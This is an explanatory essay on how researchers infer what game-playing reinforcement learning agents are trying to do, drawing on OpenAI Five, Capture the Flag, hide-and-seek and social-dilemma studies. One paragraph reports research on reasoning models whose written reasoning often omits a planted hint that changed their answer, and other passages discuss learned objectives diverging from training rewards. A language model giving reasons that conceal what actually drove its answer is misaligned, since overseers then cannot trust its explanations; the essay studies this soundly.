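# Inferring what a game-playing reinforcement learning agent is trying to do from its behaviour

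## Why a game-playing policy cannot be asked what it is doing

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a scoring rule turns what happens into numbers, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely. Games suit this method because a computer can play millions of them and keep score itself. Agents trained this way have beaten the best human players at backgammon, Go and poker.

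Training produces a policy, a function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network outputs moves without explanations, so anyone who wants to know what the agent is trying to do has to infer it from the play or from the numbers inside the network.

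OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built to play the video game Dota 2, shows how hard that can be. On April 13, 2019 it became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport, winning two games to none against OG. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) documented how it worked, down to the size of each reward, in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but admitted that they often could not tell what it intended.

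### The game

Two teams of five play Dota 2 on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other team's ancient. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march constantly from each base towards the other along three paths called lanes, attacking any enemies they meet. Towers guard the lanes, and a team normally has to destroy a lane's towers one by one, starting with the outermost, before it can threaten the base.

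Killing creeps and enemy heroes earns gold and experience. Experience raises a hero's level and gold buys items, so a hero who struggles to kill one creep early on can kill many with a single stroke by the end. A hero who dies is out of play for a while, unless the player pays gold to return immediately (a "buyback"). Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and fog hides the rest.

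OpenAI Five played a version of Dota 2 with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items that let a player control several units at once.

### What goes in and what comes out

The game runs at 30 frames a second and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, so it makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. For each decision, the network receives roughly 16,000 numbers that encode information such as positions, health and items. A human player could find nearly all of this information too, but only by clicking around the map and through menus. The network returns a single action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, along with settings for the target unit, the spot on the ground and a delay of up to three frames. In the games against OG, the average number of such options at each step ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero.

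Five copies of the same network, with identical parameters, control the five heroes. Most of the network's 159 million parameters are in an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent component that carries a set of internal numbers, called the hidden state, from one moment to the next. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, but they let a hero's action depend on something that happened a minute ago as well as on the current frame.

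Hand-written rules, rather than the network, produced some of the behaviour spectators saw. These rules decided which items to buy and which abilities to improve, and controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases to the heroes. A script also decided when to use buybacks until December 2018, when OpenAI gave that decision to the network. Buybacks before then were therefore not direct evidence of the network's plans.

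### How OpenAI trained it

The network learned through self-play, with no human games to imitate. In 80% of the games the latest version played against itself, and in the other 20% it played against a past version to keep it from forgetting how to handle older strategies. Its parameters started out random. OpenAI (2018) reported that an earlier version's heroes walked aimlessly around the map in their first games. By the time of the match against OG, the network had trained on about 45,000 years of play over ten months, according to OpenAI's account of the finals.

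A reward function scores outcomes during training, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise that score. The obvious reward for a game, one for winning and nothing else, arrives only after thousands of decisions, so it is hard to work out which of them deserve the credit. OpenAI therefore used a shaped reward, which also rewarded intermediate events. Brooke Chan, a software engineer on the project, compared this to dog training in a talk transcribed in Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Lightning Talks and Panel (Video + Transcript)* (2019). A trainer who waits for a dog to roll over on its own will wait forever, so the trainer first gives treats for lying down, then for leaning to one side. The main benefit of shaping was speed. In a small experiment with a reward based only on winning or losing, Berner and colleagues still trained an agent that reliably beat a hand-scripted opponent, though it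 needed far more play.

The team set the payments at the start of the project from its own knowledge of the game. These are some of them:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks (a building in the enemy base) | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on its tier | Whole team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | One hero |
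| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty of −0.6 because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which are each rewarded separately. Without the penalty, the total reward for a kill would be too large.

Several adjustments come on top. Each hero's reward has the opposing team's average subtracted from it, so that nothing can benefit both sides. Every payment except the one for winning shrinks by a factor of 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time, because heroes grow so powerful that late events would otherwise swamp early ones. And a setting with the name "team spirit" controls how far heroes share. If ρᵢ is what hero *i* earned and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero receives

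rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit. At τ = 0 each hero collects only its own earnings, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same amount. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the course of training.

The algorithm looks beyond the next payment. It maximises a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with γ slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues translate γ into a time horizon, H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. A γ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. Over the project OpenAI lengthened the horizon from one minute to fourteen.

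The network outputs both its actions and an estimate of this sum for the current situation, called the value function. When a stretch of play brings in more reward than the value function predicted, the training algorithm makes the actions in that stretch slightly more probable, and when it brings in less, the algorithm makes them slightly less probable. Training also adjusts the value estimates towards the rewards received.

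### No channel for a question

This procedure does not take into account why a network acts as it does. Suppose one network attacks a tower as part of a sound plan and another attacks it out of a habit that happens to work. If the same reward follows, training reinforces the attack in both. No step requires an explanation from the network, and no step would work better if the network had one.

The policy also has no way to receive a question, because its 16,000 inputs describe the state of a game and have no room for a sentence. The output closest to a comment is the value estimate, which drops when a fight goes badly, but this single number does not show which future events make it high or low. An observer cannot read messages between teammates either, because the 2018 version had no explicit communication channel between heroes and the final one only pooled part of the processed observations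 across the five copies.

The network receives its inputs without any explanation of what they mean. Chan gave the example of a hero who can turn invisible. A human player can read what the ability does, but the network only receives a value that changes from 0 to 1, without the engineers' label "invisible", while many other values change at the same moment. It has to learn any associations with that value from what tends to happen after it changes.

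For a time, the inputs to the 2018 version of OpenAI Five did not include the areas of the map where one hero can rain projectiles. OpenAI reported that heroes still learned to walk out of these areas, though not to avoid walking in, because they were responding to their own falling health. A spectator would naturally have described a hero as dodging the projectiles, but the network had no information that there were any.

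Chan said of the system that "there was no way to really ask it what it was thinking". It learned so differently from people that the team struggled to interpret what it was trying to do, so they could not say whether it was doing the right thing. They had metrics and statistics from its games, but always relied on their own intuition to interpret them. Few of them had much of that intuition, because by Chan's count only about four people on the team had ever played Dota. Human testers could answer questions, but Chan learned to be skeptical of their verdicts on the agent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, makes the general point that reinforcement learning agents have no explicitly modelled beliefs or reasoning, so observers can infer their intentions only probabilistically.

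Unlike OpenAI Five, agents built on language models can write out their reasons before they act, though these may not be their real reasons. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a user's suggestion of an answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, the written reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. These rates are approximate, because different ways of classifying the same answers moved the overall figure by up to 13 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Still, a stated reason at least gives researchers something to check.

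### Three senses of intent

Berner and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hero next to an enemy tower. The agent may be planning to attack the tower, or it may just be dealing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds, and both would produce the same attack command. Which description is right also depends on what "intent" means, and people who argue about what an agent "wants" often have different things in mind.

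One meaning of what an agent is "trying to do" is the reward it was trained on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this the base objective. A reading in this sense is correct if it matches the reward function the developers used, which can be checked by looking it up. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) adds that the individual numbers mean little by themselves. A reward function expresses an ordering of ways of playing from better to worse, and many sets of numbers can express the same ordering.

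Looking up the reward for a tower does not help much in telling whether a hero plans to destroy it, because a hero that only damages the tower also earns reward. Two-thirds of the reward accrues gradually as the tower loses health, and the last third comes when it falls. An outer tower worth 2.25 therefore gives 1.5 for the damage and 0.75 for the destruction.

A deeper limitation, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, is that an agent's actions no longer depend on the base objective (here the reward) once training has finished. The reward shaped OpenAI Five's network during training, but if someone had deleted the table of rewards on the morning of the match against OG, OpenAI Five would have played the same games.

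Intent can also mean the goal that best predicts what the agent will choose, especially in situations it has not met before. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure how well a candidate goal predicts an agent's choices. For each degree to which the goal can be achieved, they work out how an agent would behave if it achieved the goal to that degree and were otherwise as random as possible. They then keep the version that best predicts the agent's actual choices. An agent that acts at random gets the lowest score, and one that always takes the uniquely best action for the goal gets the highest.

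New situations matter because several goals can predict the same behaviour in familiar ones. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors, and learns to do so in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may head for the doors or for the red objects. If it reliably goes for the red objects, then "reach red things" is the correct reading of its intent in this predictive sense, although nobody rewarded redness itself.

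The tower question can, in principle, be answered in the same way. Suppose an enemy hero steps into range, and attacking that hero would do more damage over the next few seconds than attacking the tower. An agent that maximises short-term damage should switch targets, and one that is set on destroying the tower should often stay. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a more general test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action also guaranteed to bring the outcome about. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would not light the fire if the money were coming anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.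 Applying the test to the game means making the tower certain to fall without the agent's help. An agent that was attacking to bring the tower down then has no reason to stay, but one that was attacking to do damage still does.

The hero might also stay for neither reason. Psychologists distinguish goals from habits by making an outcome unrewarding, for instance by moving the water in a rat's maze. Abel and Ho explain that a rat that stops going to the old place after minimal retraining shows evidence of a goal, while one that keeps going there may just have a habit. Similarly, a network that has attacked thousands of towers might keep attacking one even when this can no longer affect whether it falls. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test assumes that the agent adapts well to such changes, an assumption that can fail when a network faces circumstances it never met in training.

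Failure is also ambiguous. An agent that never takes the tower may not be trying to, or may not be good enough to succeed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts this ambiguity among the basic weaknesses of purely behavioural tests.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask, for example, how an observer would tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. Similarly, the hero might be trying to destroy this tower, any tower, or this tower provided no enemy turns up. They seem right that the list of possible goals, which the observer has to supply, has no natural end, but the goals on it are not all equally good explanations. "Destroy the tower"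 and "deal the most damage now" predict different moves when the enemy hero steps into range, so the hero's next move will be evidence against one of them.

The last meaning of intent concerns what is inside the network. In this sense, a hero plans to destroy the tower if something in the network represents the tower's future fall and that representation steers the hero's actions. This is looser than Hubinger and colleagues' concept of a mesa-objective, which exists only if the network internally searches through options and scores them against an explicit objective.

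An agent can look purposeful without meeting this standard. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle although nothing in the cap is working towards that result. The purpose was the designer's. OpenAI Five could in theory contain many learned reactions, such as attacking the nearest building when no enemy hero is close, which together bring down towers as efficiently as a plan would. Saying "It is trying to destroy the tower" would then predict its behaviour correctly but misdescribe the mechanism behind it.

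A correct reading in this sense requires finding a forecast inside the network and showing that the agent acts because of it. The value function, for example, forecasts future reward from the same hidden state used to choose actions, yet after training one could delete its output without changing any move. Berner and colleagues tried to answer their own question by training decoders, small models that use the hidden state to predict events such as a tower's fall. A successful prediction shows that the hidden state contains the information. Showing that the hero attacks because of that information would require changing it and seeing whether the hero does something else.

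## What game statistics show about an agent's aims

A game engine can log every move, so the easiest evidence to collect about an agent is a count of something it did, such as games won, shots fired or boxes moved. Counts are most useful for intent in the predictive sense, because an agent that often does something in one kind of situation will probably do it there again. To infer a goal from a frequency, though, the observer has to assume a reason for the behaviour, and several reasons usually fit.

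### Winning and aiming

OpenAI Five's headline win rate of 99.4% comes from online games that OpenAI opened to the public from April 18 to 21, 2019, shortly after the match against OG. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. In 3,140 of those wins, the humans abandoned the game, sometimes right after an unfavourable choice of heroes and before any play. The researchers counted these as wins because OpenAI Five never abandons games, but noted that a small number probably ended for technical or personal reasons.

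Excluding the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%, so the win rate is still a sound measure of strength. It is weaker evidence about aims, because 44% of the wins were abandoned games in which nobody saw how OpenAI Five would have finished, for example whether it would have gone straight for the ancient or collected more gold and destroyed more towers on the way.

A high win rate also does not show that a policy is directed at winning. Training maximised the shaped reward rather than wins, and a policy can win more often without earning more of that reward. While debugging, a member of OpenAI's team set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero and found that the altered network won about 55% of its games against the original. The altered network earned about the same shaped reward as the original, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had never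 found the improvement.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) looked more closely at how agents trained at DeepMind won games of Capture the Flag, a mode of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena. Each team tries to capture the other team's flag by carrying it back to its own base. Players can tag opponents by shooting them. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their own base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. In a tournament on maps new to both sides, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans.

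The agents shot faster and more accurately than the humans, but these advantages seem to explain only part of their success. The agents hit with 80% of their shots, against 48% for the humans. On average they tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after it came into view, against 559 for the humans. Jaderberg and colleagues tested the effect of accuracy by discarding some of the agents' successful tags, without retraining them, in games against Quake's built-in, hand-written bots. When accuracy fell from 80% to about 40%, the agents' chance of winning fell only from 100% to 90%. At human-level accuracy they still won more often than humans did, although their average margin in flags was about the same as the humans'. Increasing the average time to a successful tag to as much as 375 milliseconds did not hurt the agents' performance, and at 448 milliseconds they still won 85% of games.

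So accurate shooting was one of several causes of the agents' success. The test doesn't show what the agents were trying to achieve by shooting. An agent that tags opponents to protect a teammate carrying the flag could have the same accuracy as one that tags whoever comes into view.

Reaction times are even harder to interpret. Jaderberg and colleagues call their measure a proxy, because a player who is already facing the right way will seem to react quickly. OpenAI Five's average reaction time of 217 milliseconds follows from its design. It observes every fourth frame and its action takes effect one observation later, so it responds to any surprise after 5 to 8 frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds. People tend to react faster to an attack they expect, so a quick reaction is weak evidence that a person expected the attack. OpenAI Five's reaction time does not vary with the state of the game,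 so it is not evidence of what the agent expected.

### Aggression as a rate of fire

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, inferred something like a motive directly from a count. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each, and each apple grows back after a while. An agent can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. Neither player gets a reward for this, so the only benefit of hitting a rival is having the apples to oneself.

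Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of times an agent fired, divided by the time both players were in the game. Without this division, an agent that had just removed its rival would look peaceful while it ate the apples alone. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each of many versions of the game, varying how fast apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out. Agents fired more where apples were scarce and where a hit removed the rival for longer.

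This pattern supports the reading that the agents fire to get rid of competition. So does the finding that agents trained to give more weight to future reward fired more, as one would expect if firing takes time now and brings apples later. Where apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even these agents did not learn to fire.

But the rate of fire also depends on skill. Agents with larger neural networks fired more than agents with smaller ones, and Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of aiming at a moving opponent. Collecting apples peacefully is easier to learn. A low rate of fire may therefore come from an agent that has nothing to gain by shooting, or from one that never learned to shoot well enough to benefit from it. The measure can also overstate aggression because it counts shots rather than hits. If two agents remove their rival equally often,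 the one with worse aim will look more aggressive.

Wolfpack, the second game Leibo and colleagues studied, shows a different ambiguity. Two wolves chase a prey, and both earn more if they are close together when one catches it. Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture. Two quite different strategies produced high scores. In one, the wolves found each other first and then hunted together. In the other, a wolf found the prey and waited beside it for its partner. The average does not show which strategy a wolf has learned, and an observer would need to know this to predict where a lone wolf would go next.

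Leibo and colleagues write of their agents' "motivation", but they say their model covers only cooperation that arises by habit, because its learning algorithm belongs to a family that researchers consider a candidate theory of habit learning in animals. The rates of fire come from separate agents, each trained under its own conditions, so they show how scarcity during training affects what an agent learns. Testing for a goal would require moving one trained agent from scarcity to plenty and seeing whether it stopped firing.

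### Counts that mark a change of strategy

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used counts to track what agents learned over hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but they get no reward for touching them. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each game. At each step after that, the hiders get a reward of +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite.

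At first the hiders just ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games the hiders began to build forts out of boxes. After another 75 million the seekers learned to drag ramps to the forts and jump in, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps away at the edge of the area before building. By 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" on it to the fort, which surprised the researchers. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while holding the box underneath it. The hiders then learned to lock every box first.

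Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents had locked, separately for the preparation phase and the rest of the game. Several of the new strategies left a mark:

| New strategy | Change in the counts |
|---|---|
| Hiders build forts | They move and lock more boxes during preparation |
| Seekers use ramps | Ramps move more in the main phase |
| Seekers surf on boxes | Boxes move slightly more in the main phase |
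| Hiders lock all boxes | They lock more boxes during preparation |

The reward would have been less informative than the counts. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Still, the counts mainly confirm what the researchers could see in the games. Surfing, the most original strategy, produced only a slight rise in box movement, and nobody could have worked out from that rise what the seekers were doing.

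Baker and colleagues warn that such measures are ambiguous because total movement does not include direction. Dragging a ramp towards a fort adds the same amount to the total as dragging it away. They also trained some agents without any hide-and-seek reward, rewarding them instead for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. When a situation was defined only by the positions of the boxes, these agents also moved boxes around consistently. In another game, hiders had to protect food from seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and built a small fort around them. A record of boxes moved would look much the same whether the fort enclosed the food or the seekers.

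One of their figures seems to me to carry less than they put on it.

Baker and colleagues observed that hiders often fetch separate boxes and bring them to the same building site, which suggests that the hiders divide the work. They also cite the number of boxes locked during preparation, which was 25% higher for teams of two hiders and 36% higher for teams of three than for a single hider. This is weaker evidence, because extra players would raise the count even if each ignored the others.

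To check what the agents had learned, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They reset the last layer of each agent's network, trained the network further on the task, and compared it with networks that started from scratch or from the novelty-seeking training. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at keeping track of boxes that had disappeared behind a wall. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than networks that started from scratch, and ended up no better at it.

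That last result is surprising, because these agents build forts in hide-and-seek. Agents from the earliest stage, before any use of tools, also did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks store their skills in a tangled form that is hard to reuse. The tests measure how well training carries over to a new task, so they do not show that the hiders had some other aim in hide-and-seek. But they are evidence against the hiders having a general ability to build shelters, which the rising counts of moved and locked boxes might suggest.

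The researchers in these studies decided in advance what to count, but Jaderberg and colleagues also tried to derive categories from the data. They cut recorded games into two-second pieces and described each moment by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as which room the agent was in, whether it could see its teammate and who held each flag. A neural network compressed each piece into a short list of numbers, and a statistical method used these lists to sort the pieces into 32 groups by similarity. The researchers could then compare how often different players showed each kind of behaviour.

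Some groups matched tactics that human players know, such as following a teammate, defending the home base, or "camping" in the opponents' base until their flag reappears. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Agents defended the home base more often towards the end. Over the same period, their training reward, which the system adjusted automatically, came to penalise flags captured by opponents twice as heavily. This is consistent with the increase in defence, but the timing alone does not prove that one change caused the other. The mix of behaviours was closest to that of humans after 200,000 of the 450,000 training games and became less similar with further training.

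People name the groups that the method finds, and a name can imply a purpose. "Camping" implies that the agent is waiting for the flag. But tagged opponents also reappear in their own base, so the agent might be waiting there to tag them again. To decide between these, one would have to look at what the agent does when the flag returns in one direction and an opponent appears in another.

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained simulated humanoids to play two-a-side football, rewarding both teammates when their team scored. They took some of their measures from the analysis of real sport. They report that the players first acted individually and later began to pass, move into space and take up defensive positions, and that better teams moved better and coordinated more. They conclude that the players understand the value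 of a teammate having the ball.

Sports statistics have an advantage over invented ones because analysts have already tried them on players whose aims are not in doubt. But the simulated game differs from the real one in ways that affect the numbers. The ball bounces back off the edges of the pitch, so a shot at the touchline may be a mistake or a deliberate rebound. The players receive positions as numbers without having to look around, and Liu and colleagues think this probably discourages running backwards or hanging back. If the players rarely hang back, then, it may not mean they are attack-minded. The players also learned to move by imitating recordings of people, and practised skills such as dribbling and shooting in separate drills. Training on full matches kept encouraging them to play as they had in the drills, so a high rate of dribbling may partly result from that earlier practice.

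### Counting the engineers' decisions

In OpenAI Five's matches, hand-written rules with a fixed schedule determined which of a hero's four abilities to strengthen at each level and which main items to buy. Statistics about these choices therefore describe the rules rather than the network.

Spectators could not tell which of OpenAI Five's choices were scripted and which came from the network. After the match against OG, Dotabuff, a website for Dota 2 players, published an article on what people could learn from OpenAI Five's frequent buybacks and its even spread of gold. One commenter wrote that human players using the hero Viper first strengthen Nethertoxin, an ability that helps Viper kill creeps for gold. OpenAI Five started with Poison Attack, which is better for killing heroes, and the commenter concluded that it puts killing heroes ahead of collecting gold.

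The script set the order. Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen, known to Dota players as Tortedelini, for "guides and builds", so what looked like the agent's preference may well have been a human's advice. The reader also noted that Viper kept moving around the map to attack and collected gold between attacks. The network did control that behaviour, but the script may still have influenced it, because a hero with a strong attack has more reason to look for fights. OpenAI randomly varied the schedules during training, so the network had some experience of other orders. Giving Viper Nethertoxin first and watching whether it still roamed would help show whether the roaming depended on the scripted order.

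Another commenter thought OpenAI Five was unselfish, partly because its heroes bought wards, which reveal the area around them, and dust, which reveals invisible enemies. Scripts controlled these purchases too. The script chose who bought shared items such as wards using a prediction of how the heroes would rank in wealth at the end of the game, decoded from the network's hidden state. This followed the human custom that the poorest hero buys them. The same commenter mentioned that heroes teleported immediately to help each other, which is better evidence because the network controlled teleporting.

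Even when the network does make a decision, its structure can produce a pattern that looks like a purpose. OpenAI (2018) reported that heroes in an earlier version often dropped wards seemingly in the direction they were walking. A single output of the network chose both where to walk and where to put a ward, and the engineers suspected that training had adapted it mainly to walking. They split it into two copies, which started out identical and could then develop separately. OpenAI did not publish ward positions from before and after the split, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. A spectator with a map of the wards could have concluded that the heroes wanted to see what lay ahead, which is a sensible reason to place one, but the engineers' explanation does not require that aim.

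Game statistics can also reflect the reward used in training. At one stage OpenAI Five's heroes tended to gather in a single lane and fight any opponents who arrived. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to random lanes during training and subtracting 0.15 from their reward for every second spent in the wrong one. A table of how long each hero spends in each lane would therefore reflect both that penalty and anything the network had learned about where a hero is useful.

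### What an average leaves out

Suppose an agent spends a share *d(s)* of its time in situation *s*, and takes action *a* there with probability π(a|s). The overall rate of the action is

rate(a) = Σₛ d(s) π(a|s)

Many different policies give the same total in a game statistic. Suppose a hero has 100 chances to attack a tower, and in four of them an enemy hero is also in range and would take more damage. An agent set on destroying the tower attacks it all 100 times. An agent that deals as much damage as it can right now attacks the tower 96 times and the enemy hero four times. In a table of averages, 100% and 96% look like the same behaviour, even though the first agent always attacks the tower and the second never does in the four cases where their aims lead to different moves.

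Collecting more games makes the averages more precise but no more informative about the agent's aim. The analyst has to pick out the few moments when rival aims would lead to different choices, which requires having those aims in mind already. The agent's choices also affect how many such moments there are. An agent that avoids enemy heroes will rarely have to choose between a hero and a tower, so its record will contain little evidence about which it would prefer.

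Analysts still influence the categories when a computer finds them. Jaderberg and colleagues chose the 56 facts, the two-second pieces and the number of groups. A tactic that takes half a minute appears in their data as a series of fragments, and one that depends on a fact outside the list may not appear as a separate group.

### Comparing agents with each other and with people

Comparing agents deals with some of these problems. Researchers often train ablated agents, which lack one component of the full system, and count the same behaviour in the full and ablated versions. The full Capture the Flag agent has two recurrent networks, one of which updates more slowly. Jaderberg and colleagues found camping in the opponents' base only in agents with this slower network. Since the ablated agents played on the same kinds of maps against the same bots, the game alone cannot explain the camping.

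A similar comparison used a version of the game without opponents, in which two teammates fetch flags. The full agents scored 37 flags per match, agents without the slower network scored 23, and agents trained by self-play with a hand-set reward scored 9. Shooting accuracy cannot explain the gap because there was nobody to shoot, which supports the view that the full agents were better at finding their way and working together.

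Human baselines also provide a point of comparison. An accuracy of 80% means little until we know that experienced players manage 48%. But people and agents rarely play under the same conditions. The humans in this study saw a sharper picture and had finer control, which may be why 17% of their tags were at long range, compared with 0.5% of the agents'. The agents' low figure is therefore not good evidence that they prefer close combat.

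Neither kind of comparison identifies an aim by itself. An ablation shows which component a behaviour depends on, but the camping agent could still be waiting for either the flag or an opponent. A human baseline can even make a mistake more convincing. The Dotabuff reader compared Viper with human players and correctly spotted a difference, but attributed it to the wrong source.

Players can learn to beat agents on a fixed map using only how often the agents take each route. Jaderberg and colleagues let two professional games testers play repeatedly against a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map. The testers studied the routes the agents preferred, drew maps of them and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. After six hours they were winning consistently. When every game took place on a new map, they won only 25% of the time, because the routes they had recorded no longer existed.

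## What expert players read into an agent's moves

An experienced player knows what else an agent could have done at a given moment and what it risked, so they can pick out the few choices that distinguish one aim from another. OpenAI relied on such players throughout the Dota project, and they completely changed their opinion of one habit, the early buyback.

### Buying back at once

A player who spends gold on a buyback cannot spend it on items. Berner and colleagues note that people tend to save resources in case they find a better use for them later. OpenAI Five's heroes, however, bought back almost as soon as they died.

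In the talk transcribed by Girl Geek X, Chan recalled that when OpenAI first let the bots pay to revive their heroes immediately, players said the bots were wasting their money and that OpenAI should fix it. The team answered "that's what they want to do" and left the habit alone. In time, players began to see that heroes who returned immediately kept control of the map and could force more fights and take more objectives.

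On the day of the match against OG, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, tweeted that in the test games "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose" (quoted in Player.One, 2019). Dotabuff reported that in the match itself, most of the heroes bought back instantly from about level nine onwards.

Chan added that at The International in 2019, the world championship held a few months later, professionals bought back more often and much earlier in the game. Some people credited OpenAI Five. Chan called the anecdote self-serving and declined to say whether they were right. The timing alone would not show that OpenAI Five caused the change, because the game's publisher often changes the rules and players adjust.

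A tester who called the network's first buybacks bad may have been right. The behaviour the experts were judging changed in December 2018, when the network took over buyback decisions from a script. OpenAI first made the switch in all training games at once, and the network made worse choices than the script. Because both sides in self-play were now misusing them, the network began adapting the rest of its strategy to games full of bad buybacks, and its overall skill fell. OpenAI then introduced the learned version gradually, starting with none of the training games and working up to all of them. Whenever the agent's rating dropped, the team went back and tried a slower pace.

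Most of the critics probably saw the learned version, since Chan's phrase about first enabling "the AI" to buy back fits the handover in December, and Brockman's tweet came four months after it. But Chan gave no dates, and some of the earliest complaints could have been about a rule that an engineer wrote. By the match against OG, the network was certainly making the buyback decisions. Even then, other code may have influenced buybacks, because Berner and colleagues thank Adam Michalik for a "buyback saving strategy" without explaining where they used it. If that strategy made the purchasing script keep gold in reserve, it affected how often a hero could afford to come back.

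Alex Irpan, who blogs about reinforcement learning, was less sure than Chan's converts that buying back early was a good habit. Irpan wrote after the match that it might have value, or that the bot might be "just playing weird", as it often did while still winning. That doubt is reasonable, because a team that fights as well as OpenAI Five can win despite a few bad habits, and its victories don't show which habits helped. Its rating did climb faster around the time the network took over buybacks, but a major update to the game came out in the same weeks. Berner and colleagues also rated every version of the agent under the final rules, which put earlier versions at a disadvantage. A cleaner test would have the same network play both sides, with one side barred from buying back early.

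More than one aim could explain even a sound habit, such as buying back early. The admirers saw a plan to control the map. Player.One reported that Brockman found early buybacks unsurprising because the system generally favoured short-term gains. The reward function partly supports his reading. A hero earns reward for gaining gold and doesn't lose it when the gold is spent, so a buyback doesn't immediately reduce reward, while a hero waiting to return earns nothing. The buyback can reduce reward later if the hero is weaker for lack of items. Dotabuff noticed that heroes often bought back "seemingly unnecessarily" and went to kill neutral monsters for gold and experience. That fits an aim of getting back to earning at least as well as it fits a plan to hold territory, although Dotabuff also credited the buybacks with keeping the lanes under pressure.

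### An interpreter between players and engineers

Chan was one of the few people at OpenAI who knew both the game and its professional scene. Interpreting the bot became her full-time job before the match against OG. She worked out what was missing or different in its play, decided which of these mattered most, and helped turn them into changes the engineers could make.

Her informants varied a lot in skill. The first opponents were OpenAI's own staff. She rated them at 2,000 points on the game's matchmaking scale, which by her own account was generous. Contract teams at around 4,000 to 6,000 points then played every week and gave feedback. Professionals were available only occasionally.

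Much of the feedback came from competitive people right after a game, which they had often lost. Beaten teams told Chan countless times that the bot was terrible, and she would ask what was terrible about a bot that had just beaten them. She was also cautious because people have always learned Dota from the best human players, so a move that no professional would make looked wrong for that reason alone. She kept asking whether a move was bad or just different.

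Her reply to the losing teams judges the play by the result, but losers can be right about a winner's faults. In August 2018 OpenAI Five won two games out of three against a team of mostly former professionals (covered in PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*). The bots were still poor against invisible heroes and often placed wards in awkward spots. OpenAI knew about this weakness and was working on it. In the second game a player blocked a hero's path with Fissure, a spell that raises a wall of rock, and the hero stood still. Berner and colleagues later confirmed that their agent had trouble with the geometry of Fissure. The agent rated Earthshaker, the hero who casts it, lower than people do.

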